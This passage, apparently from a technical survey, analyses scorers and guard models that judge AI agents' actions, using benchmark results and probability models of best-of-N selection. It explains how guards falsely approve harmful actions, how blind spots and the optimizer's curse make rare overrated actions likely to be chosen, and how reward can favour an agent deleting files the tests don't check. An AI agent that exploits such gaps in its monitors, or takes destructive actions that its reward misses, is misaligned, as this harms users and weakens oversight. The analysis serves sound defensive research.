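| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.1% | 35.2% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| WEB-SHEPHERD (8B) | 52.0% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 43.4% | 49.2% |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

WEB-SHEPHERD did very well on web pages but performs no better than chance here. Three scorers trained on mathematics also averaged only 51% to 53%. A scorer that is good at judging one kind of step evidently needs further training to judge another.

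Li and colleagues present ToolPRM-GRPO as the best scorer overall, and it does have the highest average, but its lead comes entirely from BFCL. On the other three benchmarks, the commercial models average between 84% and 85%, while ToolPRM-GRPO averages 76%. A developer choosing a scorer for tools like those in GTA or ToolTalk would do better with a commercial model, if the cost is acceptable. ToolPRM-GRPO's result is still impressive for a 4-billion-parameter model, since the untrained Qwen3 model of the same size averaged 49.4%.

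### Why GPT-5 scored below chance on BFCL

GPT-5's 44.1% on BFCL is odd, because GPT-5 helped to check the labels. Chance could explain this one score, since random guessing on the test set's 111 choices would do as badly about one time in eight. But chance can't explain the whole BFCL column. Of the 14 scorers without special training for tools, 13 scored below 50%, and Qwen3-4B scored 30.1%, which would almost never happen by guessing. These models tend to prefer the action that is labeled as incorrect in the benchmark.

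The human check suggests that labeling errors don't explain the low accuracy on BFCL choices. BFCL supplies over a third of the benchmark, so a random sample of 100 should include about 36 BFCL choices. Even if all four disagreements were among them, only about 11% of the BFCL labels in the sample would be wrong, far too few to push good scorers below 50%.

Approving a correct label in the vote may have been easier than picking the right action in the test. The voting models were told that one action was better and answered yes or no, whereas the test asks them to choose between two unmarked actions. A model that tends to agree with what it is told could approve a label in the vote and then choose the other action in the test. Choices with split votes could also have stayed in the benchmark even though GPT-5 disagreed with their labels, since people reviewed only some of these choices.

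An example from the paper suggests another cause. A user asks an agent to copy some files into a backup folder. The action labelled wrong calls the copy tool with full file paths, and the action labelled correct first changes the working directory. The copy call fails because this tool only accepts files in the current directory, even though copying looks like the more direct step. If BFCL contains many such cases, a scorer that favours visible progress will keep choosing the wrong action, while a scorer trained on BFCL can learn the rule. ToolPRM-GRPO's 86.4% fits this explanation, but the scorer could also have learned to recognise the style of the corrections, which a model wrote. Style is unlikely to be the full explanation, because ToolSandbox has corrections of the same kind and the commercial models did well there.

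Hidden tool restrictions therefore seem the most likely cause, perhaps along with some doubtful labels. That is more worrying for someone running an agent than a bad benchmark would be, because a general model can be right about 84% of the time on most tools and still pick the wrong call more than half the time on one particular set. An average over all the tools would hide this.

### Does a better test score mean better choices?

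ToolPRMBench gives scorers only two candidates, so it doesn't show how well they choose from more. Li and colleagues tested this on GTA and BFCL by having different scorers select among eight samples and measuring the change in the agent's results. Scorers with higher ToolPRMBench accuracy improved the results more on both. Those with accuracy below 50% often made the agent perform worse than it did without selection.

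A scorer that prefers the worse of two actions more than half the time will tend to pick below-average candidates, so the agent would be better off taking the first action it proposed. *PRO-CUA* (2026) contrasts using scores to select actions with using them in training, where a policy learns from many scores at once and single mistakes partly cancel out. During selection, one wrong preference can directly decide what the agent does.

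The check also suggests that most of the BFCL labels are not wrong. If they were, scorers that agreed with them should have lowered the agent's success on BFCL, but they raised it. The check is weaker evidence about other settings, because its tasks came from the same benchmarks as the test questions. A scorer can do well on both the tasks and the questions by being suited to GTA and BFCL, without being good at judging tool calls in general.

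### Labelling every step of an attempt

In AgentProcessBench, by Fan and colleagues, the model under test reads an agent's complete attempt and labels each step +1 for correct and useful, 0 for neutral, or −1 for incorrect or harmful. The benchmark contains 1,000 attempts with 8,509 steps in total. Five models produced the attempts on 200 tasks, which range from answering questions with web searches to serving customers under a company's rules.

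Two people labelled each attempt independently, agreeing on 89.1% of the steps, and settled the rest by discussion. They could consult labels suggested by three language models, which may have made them agree more often. To test this, the team had a separate group label 100 attempts without the suggestions, and that group agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of the steps. Even a very good scorer would therefore probably not match much more than 85% to 90% of the labels.

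Gemini 3 Flash came close to that, with a step accuracy of 81.6% when it reasoned before answering. Kimi K2.5, also with reasoning, followed with 75.9%, and the best openly available Qwen3 model reached 68.5%. According to the step counts in the paper, roughly 63% of all steps carry the label +1, so a program that approved every step would match about 63% of the labels. Eight of the 20 models did worse than that.

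Finding the first mistake was harder, and Gemini 3 Flash was correct on 65.8% of the attempts. Its accuracy was probably lower on attempts that contained a mistake, because the metric also counts an attempt as correct when the model and the annotators both find no error. Of the 1,000 attempts, 472 succeeded, many of them presumably without any error. On the longest quarter of the attempts, first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model.

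Step accuracy and first-error accuracy differ partly because of a labelling rule. After an agent makes a mistake, annotators also mark later steps −1 if they depend on it, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. For example, if an agent looks up the wrong customer and then changes that customer's booking, both steps get −1. A model that marks only the second step −1 matches one of the two labels but gets no credit for finding the first error. The first error matters most when an agent is about to act, because stopping there prevents the errors that follow from it.

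Because the model reads the whole attempt, these figures don't directly measure how well it judges an action before it is taken. Its instructions are to judge each step only on what was known at the time, but a model can't reliably ignore an error message it has already read. How much worse it would do without hindsight is unclear, because the benchmark has no version that hides what happened next.

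The team also used the labels to select finished attempts. For each task in a set from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, a model chose one of eight attempts. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning chose correctly 56.6% of the time when it relied only on its verdict about the final result, and 64.2% when it used its step labels to choose among the attempts it thought had succeeded. Perfect selection would have reached 77.4%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, which would make the gain about four tasks. Higher step accuracy does not always lead to better choices. Gemini 3 Flash had beaten DeepSeek V3.2 on step accuracy by more than five points, but it reached 58.5% with the same two-stage method, tested here without the extra reasoning.

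### The lean towards approval

Even the strongest models that Fan and colleagues tested are biased towards a score of +1 and often label neutral steps as useful. Neutral steps are hard to recognise because their value often depends on what the agent does next.

*CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a test involving agents that operate a desktop computer, shows this tendency more clearly. Experts picked out 346 important actions from attempts by seven agents, of which 182 were good actions that were not obvious and 164 were bad actions that looked reasonable. This selection makes the test harder than a random sample of steps would be, but a scorer is most needed to catch mistakes that look reasonable.

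In the original tests, the most accurate single model, GLM-4.5V, judged 67.9% of actions correctly. It approved 55.5% of the bad actions and rejected only 11.0% of the good ones. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent results for GPT-5 and Qwen3.6-27B under two sets of instructions. Under the first, the model judges the latest action from the screens up to and just after it. Under the second, it reviews the whole attempt, including redundant steps and the first error.

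| Scorer | Instructions | Accuracy | Bad actions approved | Good actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Judge the latest action | 77.7% | 38.4% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | Review the whole attempt | 74.9% | 14.0% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Judge the latest action | 67.3% | 63.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Review the whole attempt | 70.8% | 28.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Shang and colleagues' method | 81.3% | 26.1% | 12.2% |

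GPT-5 is about equally accurate under the two sets of instructions, but it makes different mistakes. Under one set it approves more than a third of the bad actions, while under the other it approves about a seventh of them and rejects over a third of the good ones. The tendency to approve actions therefore depends partly on how a developer words the request, and accuracy alone is a poor guide to how many false approvals to expect.

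*CUARewardBench* attributes the leniency to the narrower view, because some bad actions look fine until later steps reveal the damage. This is plausible, but the instructions for judging whole attempts also tell the model to be cautious about declaring success, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of wording from the effect of information. If the narrower view is the main cause, a scorer that judges an action before it happens should be more lenient still, because it doesn't even have the screen that follows the action.

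Shang and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B by more than ten points without retraining it. Their method divides an attempt into groups of steps that serve the same subgoal, scores each action within its group, and multiplies that score by a score for the group. An action that scores 0.8 in a group that scores 0.4 gets 0.32, which counts as bad because it is below the cut-off of 0.4. The method needs the later steps in each group, so it suits training agents, for which the team designed it, better than judging actions before they are taken.

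Developers can also combine several judgements and act only when they agree. *CUARewardBench* tested an ensemble of three model-and-prompt combinations, using two models, and accepted a verdict only if it was unanimous. Based on the published rates, this ensemble approved about 12% of the bad actions, far fewer than GLM-4.5V alone. However, it reached no verdict on more than half of the 346 actions, so an agent using it would need another way to decide those cases.

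### When errors are rare

About half of the actions in CUARewardBench are bad, but most agents make fewer mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of 1,000 actions are bad and that GPT-5 judges them with the error rates in the table. When it judges only the latest action, it flags about 55 of the bad actions, misses the other 35, and wrongly flags 70 good ones. When it reviews the whole attempt, it flags about 77 of the bad actions but also 320 good ones. More than half of the warnings are false in the first case and about four-fifths in the second, so a user who had to check every one would soon stop taking them seriously.

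In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label all 5,634 steps in attempts at 278 computer tasks, and only about 500 steps were errors. A judge that approved every step would be about 91% accurate, so the paper reports what share of the errors each judge finds and what share of its warnings are right. The best judge in its comparison, which combined DeepSeek V4 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, found 43.0% of the errors, and 48.7% of its warnings were right. In a later test by Shang and colleagues, their own method found 57.2% of the errors, but only 30.6% of its warnings were right.

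These numbers are probably worse than a scorer would achieve on ordinary tasks, because Wan and colleagues used their own system to select attempts whose outcome was unclear from the screenshots. But the judges still missed around half of the errors, even though they had the full attempt, including everything that happened after each step.

Wan and colleagues also list OS-Critic Bench, which comes closer to testing judgments made before an action is taken. It labels 738 unexecuted candidate actions for computer-using agents. Tests like this one, WebRewardBench and ToolPRMBench matter most for choosing actions, because the scorer can't see an action's result.

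Newer models may do better on all of these tests. Developers have released several stronger generations since GPT-5 appeared in August 2025. Larger Qwen3 models did better on ToolPRMBench, and models that reason before answering mostly did better on AgentProcessBench, so better general ability seems to help. But the BFCL results show that a scorer still needs to be tested on the tools it will judge.

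### Useful actions and harmful ones

The labels in these tests mainly record whether an action helps with the task. In WebRewardBench, a rejected action is one that the demonstrator didn't take and that would have worked less well. In ToolPRMBench, typical errors are a wrong tool or a wrong argument. AgentProcessBench gives the same −1 label for breaking a company rule as for misreading a search result.

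*CUARewardBench* goes a little further by counting an attempt as failed if it leaves unwanted changes that someone would have to repair. Its annotators label an action by its effect on the chance of success, so an agent that completes a spreadsheet but deletes a neighbouring column should get a bad label for the deletion. The benchmark doesn't distinguish a deleted column that the user can restore from one that they can't.

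*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) warns that more capable agents can reach the right final result in undesirable ways. Checking only the result would miss this, which is another reason to look at individual steps. The paper's 67,000 human step annotations are used to grade agents on long computer tasks, but researchers could also use such labels to test scorers.

The accuracy figures above count every mistake equally, whether it wastes a turn or destroys the only copy of a file. Two scorers with the same step accuracy could therefore differ greatly in the damage they allow. To distinguish them, a test needs labels for the severity of each action's consequences. Researchers measure guard models on separate benchmarks that label harm directly.

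## How scoring errors grow when an agent picks the best of many actions

A scorer's accuracy on single decisions doesn't tell a developer how risky it is to run an agent with it. The agent makes many decisions in one task and may draw many candidates at each, so a rare error gets many chances to occur. Basic probability shows how fast the risk grows, and how much the answer depends on the kind of error. (The numbers are invented unless they come with a source.)

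### Many decisions in a row

Suppose an agent picks the right action with probability $p$ at every turn, independently of the other turns. The probability that all $T$ actions are right is then $p^T$. With $p = 0.95$ and 20 turns, this is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. For a 95% chance of getting all 20 right, the agent would need $p \approx 0.997$.

Real mistakes cluster because some tasks are harder than others. If the agent is always right on half of its tasks and right 90% of the time on the other half, its average accuracy is still 95%, but it gets all 20 actions right in $(1 + 0.9^{20})/2 \approx 56\%$ of tasks. For a given average accuracy, differences between tasks always raise the share of tasks in which every action is right.

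Agents also do better when they can recover from mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 5% of turns, but notices and undoes four out of five of them without using extra turns, it has a $0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$ chance of finishing 20 turns without an uncorrected mistake. This benefit disappears when the mistakes are irreversible.

A mistake can also lead the agent into situations that its scorer judges badly. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that write text under the guidance of a process scorer. With standard methods, scorer errors that look benign can build up into catastrophic failures. The paper examines backtracking, in which the model discards part of what it has written and tries again. An agent can backtrack while drafting an email, but not after sending it.

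### Approving an action or drawing another

Now suppose a guard model checks each proposed action. Let $h$ be the share of proposals that are harmful, $f$ the share of harmful proposals that the guard approves, and $t$ the share of acceptable proposals that it approves. (In this calculation, $h$ and $f$ are plain numbers and no longer stand for the history and the scorer.) The harmful share of approved actions is

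$$\frac{hf}{hf + (1-h)t}$$

Suppose 5% of proposed actions are harmful ($h$), and the guard approves 10% of harmful actions ($f$) and 90% of acceptable ones ($t$). Of 10,000 proposals, it approves 50 of the 500 harmful ones and 8,550 of the 9,500 acceptable ones. Harmful actions then make up $50/8{,}600 \approx 0.58\%$ of those approved, compared with 5% without the guard. Over 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is still $1 - (1 - 0.0058)^{100} \approx 44\%$.

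The guard divides the odds of harm by $t/f$, where $t$ is the share of acceptable actions it approves and $f$ is its false-approval rate. Here that ratio is 9. Approving every acceptable action would only reduce the harmful share of approved actions to 0.52%, while halving the false-approval rate would reduce it to 0.29%. To keep the risk over 100 steps below 1%, the guard would need a false-approval rate of about 0.17%. To be 95% confident of such a low rate, a developer would have to test the guard on more than 1,700 harmful actions without a single false approval.

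Drawing another candidate after each rejection doesn't lower the harmful share. The same policy proposes every candidate and the same guard checks it, so the one that passes has a 0.58% chance of being harmful, whether it was the first or the tenth. An agent that stopped at a rejection would do slightly better, carrying out a harmful action on $5\% \times 10\% = 0.5\%$ of its turns. But this guard rejects 14% of proposals, so such an agent would stop after about seven turns on average.

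Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe the same limit for a model that keeps writing programs until one passes a set of tests. Some wrong programs pass, so the model's accuracy can't exceed the share of passing programs that are right, however many attempts it makes. When they ran the passing programs from two benchmarks through much larger test suites, programs by weaker models failed more often. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Likewise, an unguarded policy that proposes a harmful action 0.5% of the time is safer than the policy above with its guard.

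### When the turns are not alike

The formula assumes the same risk at every turn. Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of wrong programs among those that pass the tests rises with the number of attempts, because the language model soon solves the easy tasks and the hard ones remain. In their simple model of this effect, fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program at each attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values imply that 16% of the programs that pass at the first attempt are wrong, rising to 42% at the second and 58% at the third.

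The risk also exceeds the formula's estimate when an agent's harmful proposals cluster on a few turns. Suppose the policy proposes nothing harmful on 90% of turns, and something harmful half the time on the other 10%, so the average is still 5%. On a dangerous turn, the harmful share of approved actions is $0.05/(0.05 + 0.45) = 10\%$. The average risk per turn is therefore 1%, compared with 0.58% from the formula. More proposals are rejected on dangerous turns, and the agent keeps drawing until one passes. An approval after several rejections is therefore less trustworthy than one on the first draw, and limiting the number of draws reduces the risk.

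Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts an agent should make before giving up. When they assumed that a wrong program that passes does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. When the harm was great enough, it was best to make no attempts.

The 44% figure also has a weakness, because it assumes that the 100 steps are independent. If all the false approvals fall in one task out of ten, only about 10% of tasks contain a harmful action, but those tasks contain almost six each on average. A single harmful deletion or payment may be enough to cause serious damage.

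Asking the guard several times and taking a majority vote reduces false approvals if its errors are independent from one call to the next. Three calls then cut the false-approval rate from 10% to 2.8% and the harmful share of approved actions to 0.15%. If the same harmful actions fool the guard every time, the vote catches none of them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that voting makes approvals less reliable when it raises the false-approval rate by a larger factor than the true-approval rate. Suppose one harmful action in eight fools the guard on 80% of calls, and the rest never do. One call then approves 10% of harmful actions, and a majority of three approves 11.2%, a relative increase of 12%. If errors on acceptable actions are independent, their approval rate rises from 90% to 97.2%, a relative increase of only 8%, so the harmful share rises from 0.58% to 0.60%.

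Iyengar found that the condition for voting to backfire held with real judges on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight language models.

### Making the guard stricter

Most scorers output a number, so a developer can make a guard stricter by raising the minimum score. Both approval rates then fall, and the change in the harmful share depends on which falls by a larger proportion. Suppose two guards each approve 10% of harmful actions ($f$) and 90% of acceptable ones ($t$). After their thresholds are raised, both approve 50% of acceptable actions, but the first approves 1% of harmful actions and the second 5%. The harmful share drops to 0.11% for the first guard but only to 0.52% for the second. With either guard, the agent needs about 2.1 draws per approved action, up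 from 1.2.

A plot of $t$ against $f$ for all thresholds is called an ROC curve. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a given question, the accuracy of resampling depends only on this curve and on how often the policy is right to begin with. As the threshold gets ever stricter, the harmful share approaches

$$\frac{h}{h + (1-h)k}$$

where $k$ is the slope of the curve at its strict end, the ratio of true to false approvals among the very highest scores. With $h = 5\%$, the limit is 0.05% if $k = 100$, and 5% if $k = 1$, which is no better than having no guard. Picking the highest of $N$ scores leads to the same limit as $N$ grows, but resampling with a threshold gets better accuracy for the same computing.

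A scorer's performance at the lenient end of the curve is a poor guide to its performance at the strict end. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy at a small computing budget usually can't distinguish a scorer that will level off at once from one that will become perfect. On one school mathematics question, they found scorers that did equally well with few samples but performed very differently with many. A developer who tests an agent with four candidates per turn and then deploys it with 64 is relying on a part of the curve that the test hardly measured.

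Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, relate the benefit of resampling to $t - f$, which statisticians call Youden's index. In the notation used here, a guard lowers the harmful share by

$$\frac{h(1-h)(t-f)}{hf + (1-h)t}$$

which comes to 4.4 percentage points in the original example. If $t$ and $f$ are equal, resampling changes nothing, and if $f$ is larger, it increases harm. But the index alone is a poor guide to safety. A guard with $t = 80\%$ and $f = 0$ has the same index as one with 90% and 10%, and it lets nothing harmful through.

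### Why the highest score is usually too high

Per-turn selection compares candidates and takes the top one. Suppose all $N$ candidates are equally good, with true quality $q$, and the scorer gives candidate $i$ the score $q + \sigma\varepsilon_i$, where the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each score is right on average. But the winner is the candidate with the largest error, so its score is too high by

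$$\sigma e_N, \qquad e_N = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_N)\right]$$

on average. The value of $e_N$ is 1.42 for 8 candidates and 2.51 for 100. It grows ever more slowly, roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ when $N$ is large.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which discusses managers who estimate the value of several projects and pick the one with the highest estimate. In their example with three equally good alternatives, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations.

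When all candidates are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the agent picks, but the overestimate matters if the agent also uses the score to decide whether to act at all. Suppose the agent acts only when the best score reaches a minimum, and every candidate's true quality is two standard deviations of the scoring error below that minimum. A single candidate passes by luck 2.3% of the time, the best of 8 passes 17% of the time, and the best of 100 passes 90% of the time. A developer who sets the minimum by scoring single actions and then switches to best-of-100 selection has almost removed the safeguard.

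If the candidates differ in quality, selection does some good as well. Let their true quality have standard deviation $\tau$ around the policy's average, also with a normal distribution. The winner's true quality then exceeds the average by

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}}\, e_N$$

and its score exceeds its true quality by the same expression with $\sigma^2$ on top. With $\tau = \sigma = 1$, the best of 8 is really 1.0 above average and looks 2.0 above. For the best of 100, the figures are 1.8 and 3.5. More candidates keep helping, but the scores promise twice the improvement that the agent gets. Smith and Winkler also found that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler corrected the numbers for that result in 2007, after finding an error in their simulation, but the pattern remained.

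As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected before scoring. In the normal model, this means multiplying a score's distance from the average by $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$. If the scorer is equally unreliable on every candidate, the order doesn't change, and the adjustment only helps when scores are compared with a threshold. It can change the choice when the scorer is more reliable on some actions than on others. Let $\tau = 1$ and the average be 0. A familiar action with a score of 1.5 and $\sigma = 0.5$ shrinks to 1.2, while an unfamiliar one with a score of 2 and $\sigma = 2$ shrinks to 0.4. The agent should take the familiar action, although its raw score is lower. Making this adjustment requires a trustworthy estimate of how unreliable each score is, which few scorers supply.

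These results hold only if the errors are independent and roughly normal. An error shared by all candidate actions on a turn, such as overestimating the chance that the task will succeed, shifts every score equally and doesn't affect which action is chosen. Rare but very large errors are more dangerous.

### A rare blind spot

Suppose 1% of the policy's candidates are harmful and the scorer rates them above everything else. The agent carries one out whenever at least one turns up among the $N$ candidates, so the probability is

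$$1 - 0.99^N$$

The more candidate actions an agent compares, the more likely it is to pick one that the scorer has badly overrated. Suppose each candidate independently has a 1% chance of being a bad action that the scorer rates above every good one. The chance that the agent picks such an action is then 1% with one candidate, 7.7% with 8 and 47% with 64. Over a task of 20 turns, an agent without selection has an 18% chance of taking at least one such action, while an agent that picks the best of 8 each turn has an 80% chance.

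With ordinary noise, the risk of choosing a harmful action falls as the agent compares more candidates. For example, a policy might propose harmful actions 10% of the time, and two scorers might both rank an acceptable action above a harmful one in 90% of pairs. The first scorer has ordinary noise. Its scores for harmful and acceptable actions are normally distributed with the same spread, but harmful actions score lower on average. The second scorer puts nine out of ten harmful actions at the very bottom and the remaining one, which makes up 1% of all candidates, at the very top.

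| Candidates per turn | Harmful action carried out, noisy scorer | Harmful action carried out, scorer with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 7.7% |
| 64 | 0.04% | 47% |

Under ordinary noise, a harmful action needs an increasingly large scoring error in its favor to beat the best of a growing number of acceptable ones, whereas a harmful action in the blind spot always wins. The two scorers have the same pairwise accuracy and exactly the same risk with two candidates, so a test that offers two actions at a time, as ToolPRMBench does, would rate them equally. A developer could distinguish them by drawing many candidates and inspecting the highest-scoring ones.

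Iyengar's analysis gives the general rule that, as $N$ grows, the chance that the top-scoring candidate is right approaches the share of right candidates at the very top of the score range. A threshold averages over everything the guard approves, so it can be safer or less safe than taking the maximum, depending on which candidates score highest. On the ROC curve, the blind spot makes the slope $k$ zero, so the harmful share tends to 100%.

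*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) reports that outcome reward models overrate near-miss programs, which look right but fail when run, for example because they use the wrong division operator. On average, programs that failed a test needing little compute ranked about 31 places too high. These programs are more dangerous than obviously wrong ones because they compete with the best candidates. The evidence comes from single-file Python tasks, and the programs and reward models came from the same model family, so other pairings may do better or worse.

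The formula $1 - 0.99^N$ assumes that the overrated action is equally likely at every draw. If the policy instead proposes it on every draw in 1% of turns and never in the others, the risk is 1% per turn however many actions are drawn. Real policies are probably somewhere in between. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH dataset 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. If harmful proposals are as unevenly spread across turns as right answers are across problems, the risk grows more slowly than the formula predicts, but so does the benefit of drawing more candidates.

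### What the average error leaves out

Researchers often summarise a scorer's accuracy by its mean squared error over the actions that the policy proposes. Suppose quality and scores run from 0 to 1. One scorer gives a score of 1 to harmful actions of quality 0, which make up 1% of candidates, and scores the rest exactly. Another is off by 0.1 on every candidate. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01. If the agent picks the highest-scoring candidate, it can lose at most 0.2 in quality with the second scorer, because the chosen action's score is at most 0.1 too high and a better candidate's is at most 0.1 too low. With the first scorer, it can pick a harmful action of quality 0 over one of quality close to 1.

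Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a guarantee for best-of-$N$ selection from this kind of average. Up to constants and logarithms, the agent's shortfall compared with a better policy is at most

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared error. The number $C$ measures coverage: it is small when the policy already proposes the better policy's actions fairly often, and large when it rarely does. The first term falls with more candidates, because a good one is more likely to be among them. The second grows, because the agent also draws more of the unusual candidates that the scorer has misjudged.

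The growing term is part of an upper bound, so a scorer need not get worse as $N$ grows, and the noisy scorer in the table doesn't. But Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow this way because of rare, overrated candidates. They add that a developer may be unable to tell where the turning point lies, particularly for a single request.

They also propose a selection rule whose guarantee does not worsen with more candidates. The rule draws an action at random instead of always taking the one with the top score. An action's probability is proportional to how often the policy proposes it, multiplied by how far its score lies above a cut-off. A parameter $\beta$ limits how much a high score can count. In the blind-spot example, suppose the harmful 1% score 1 and all other candidates score 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the cut-off is 0.702, and the rule picks a harmful action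 $0.01 \times (1 - 0.702)/0.1 \approx 3\%$ of the time, however many candidates the agent draws. This is far below 47%, but still three times the risk without any selection. The rule also gives up some of the benefit of selection when the highest scores are right.

### When selection improves on the policy

An imperfect scorer can still be worth using. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, give a condition under which per-turn selection does at least as well as the policy alone. Write $s$ for the agent's situation at a turn, $Q^\pi(s, a)$ for the promise of an action, and $V^\pi(s)$ for the average promise of the actions that the policy would take there. The advantage of an action is the difference:

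$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Let $\pi_N$ be the agent with selection among $N$ candidates, and $d$ the distribution of situations it encounters. Selection improves on the policy, or at least equals it, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d,\; a \sim \pi_N}\left[A^\pi(s, a)\right] \ge 0$$

The chosen actions must be at least as good as the policy's usual ones, on average over the situations the new agent gets into. The proof shows that the agent's gain in expected reward is the average difference in quality multiplied by a positive constant, so selection lowers expected reward if that difference is negative.

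Bhandari and colleagues express the advantage as the gain from a perfect selector minus the actual selector's error. Suppose the policy's actions have an average promise of 0.70, the best of each set of candidates averages 0.80, and the scorer's choices average 0.76. The possible gain is 0.10 and the selection error is 0.04, so the advantage is 0.06. The average advantage can be positive even if the scorer chooses badly on some turns. For example, an advantage of 0.02 on 95% of turns and −0.30 on the other 5% averages 0.004.

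The condition can fail. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) reports that, in an audit of a robot control policy in simulation, the usable best-of-$N$ selector did worse than a random choice. Tests on recorded decisions can also miss a failure, because they use situations that the old policy reached. Selection changes which pages the agent opens and which files it edits, so the average has to hold in the situations that selection leads to.

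A more serious limitation for safety is that $Q^\pi$ counts only what the reward counts. On the shared drive, deleting "archive" has a promise of 1 because the test program doesn't check for the lost contracts. If the policy's average promise is 0.7, the deletion has an advantage of +0.3. A scorer that chooses the deletion more often raises the average and makes the condition easier to meet. The guarantee still holds, but it covers only free space, not the loss of the contracts.

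Selection can raise the average reward while making disasters more common, even when the reward counts disasters. Suppose selection raises the success rate from 70% to 80% and the rate of disasters from 0.1% to 1%. If a disaster is $c$ times as bad as a success is good, the expected value changes by $0.10 - 0.009c$, which is positive when $c$ is below about 11. Selection may therefore be worthwhile if the disaster is losing a draft, but if it is losing a company's only copies of its contracts, $c$ is surely much larger and the agent would do better without selection. An evaluation that measures only success rates would show a ten-point improvement in both cases.

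Bhandari and colleagues' data give weak evidence that an agent's success rate can rise without its risky actions becoming rarer. Selecting among four candidate actions raised the success rate of K2-Horizon, a 375-billion-parameter model, from 73.3% to 77.9% on a set of terminal tasks. A language model checked attempts at 36 of the harder tasks for risky actions and flagged 3% of attempts without selection and about 4% with it. For a smaller Qwen3.6 model, the flagged share fell from 10% to about 3%. Neither change in the flagged share was statistically significant, and the samples were too small to detect a rise in the disaster rate from 0.1% to 1%.

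## Choosing one action at each turn

With per-turn selection, each of the agent's turns runs as follows:

1. The agent samples $N$ candidates from the policy, all from the same history $h_t$.
2. The scorer reads the history and the candidates and picks one, $a_t^*$.
3. The agent carries out $a_t^*$ and reads the result, $o_t$.
4. The agent discards the other candidates and extends the history to $h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t^*, o_t)$.

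The loop repeats until the agent submits its work or runs out of time or context, the amount of text the policy can read at once.

The history does not include the discarded candidates. If the scorer rejects the deletion of "archive" at one turn, the policy can propose it again at the next, and the scorer has to reject it every time.

The agent never carries out the rejected candidates, so it needs only one environment. Picking the best of several finished attempts takes several environments, or one that the developer can reset. Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent working on a user's own computer has no spare copies of it. Going back a few steps after a failure often doesn't rescue the attempt. In the pilot analysis for *Choosing Before Acting*, Li and colleagues found that 95% of failed tool-use attempts still couldn't be recovered after the agent went back one step, and 76%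 couldn't after four.

### Alone, in a list or in pairs

A scorer can rate each candidate alone, choose from a list, or compare candidates two at a time. In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested all three methods on agents that type commands into a terminal.

Pointwise scoring rates each candidate action separately, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. Scoring eight candidates takes eight calls, which can run in parallel. But each call includes only one candidate, so scores must be comparable across very different actions. Reading an error message and reinstalling a package might each get 6 out of 10, even if one is clearly the better next step.

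Li and colleagues add a confidence score to pointwise scoring. Their scorer estimates each candidate action's chance of success and its confidence in that estimate, and the agent takes the candidate with the highest product of the two. A candidate with an estimate of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.40, so the agent would prefer one with an estimate of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9, which scores 0.54. This resembles the Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler recommend, except that it pulls uncertain estimates towards zero instead of towards the average. The agent therefore treats an unfamiliar action as a bad one, which is cautious but can rule out good actions. Without the confidence score, average task success fell from 49.7% to 45.7%.

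Listwise selection puts all the candidates into one prompt and asks for the best, so it takes one call however many there are. The scorer can compare the candidates directly, but it has to distinguish eight possibly long commands and rank them in a single answer.

Pairwise comparison shows the scorer two candidates at a time, which makes each decision simpler. Comparing all pairs of eight candidates takes $8 \times 7 / 2 = 28$ calls. Kang and colleagues use a slightly shorter tournament. They arrange the eight candidates in a random circle and compare neighbours, then compare each of the best four with every candidate it hasn't yet been compared with. This takes 22 to 25 calls per turn, or around 500 over a 20-turn task.

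In each comparison, the scorer rates both candidates from 1 to 10 and names a winner. The result counts for more when the ratings, $s_A$ and $s_B$, are far apart:

$$w = \max\left(\frac{|s_A - s_B|}{9},\ 0.1\right)$$

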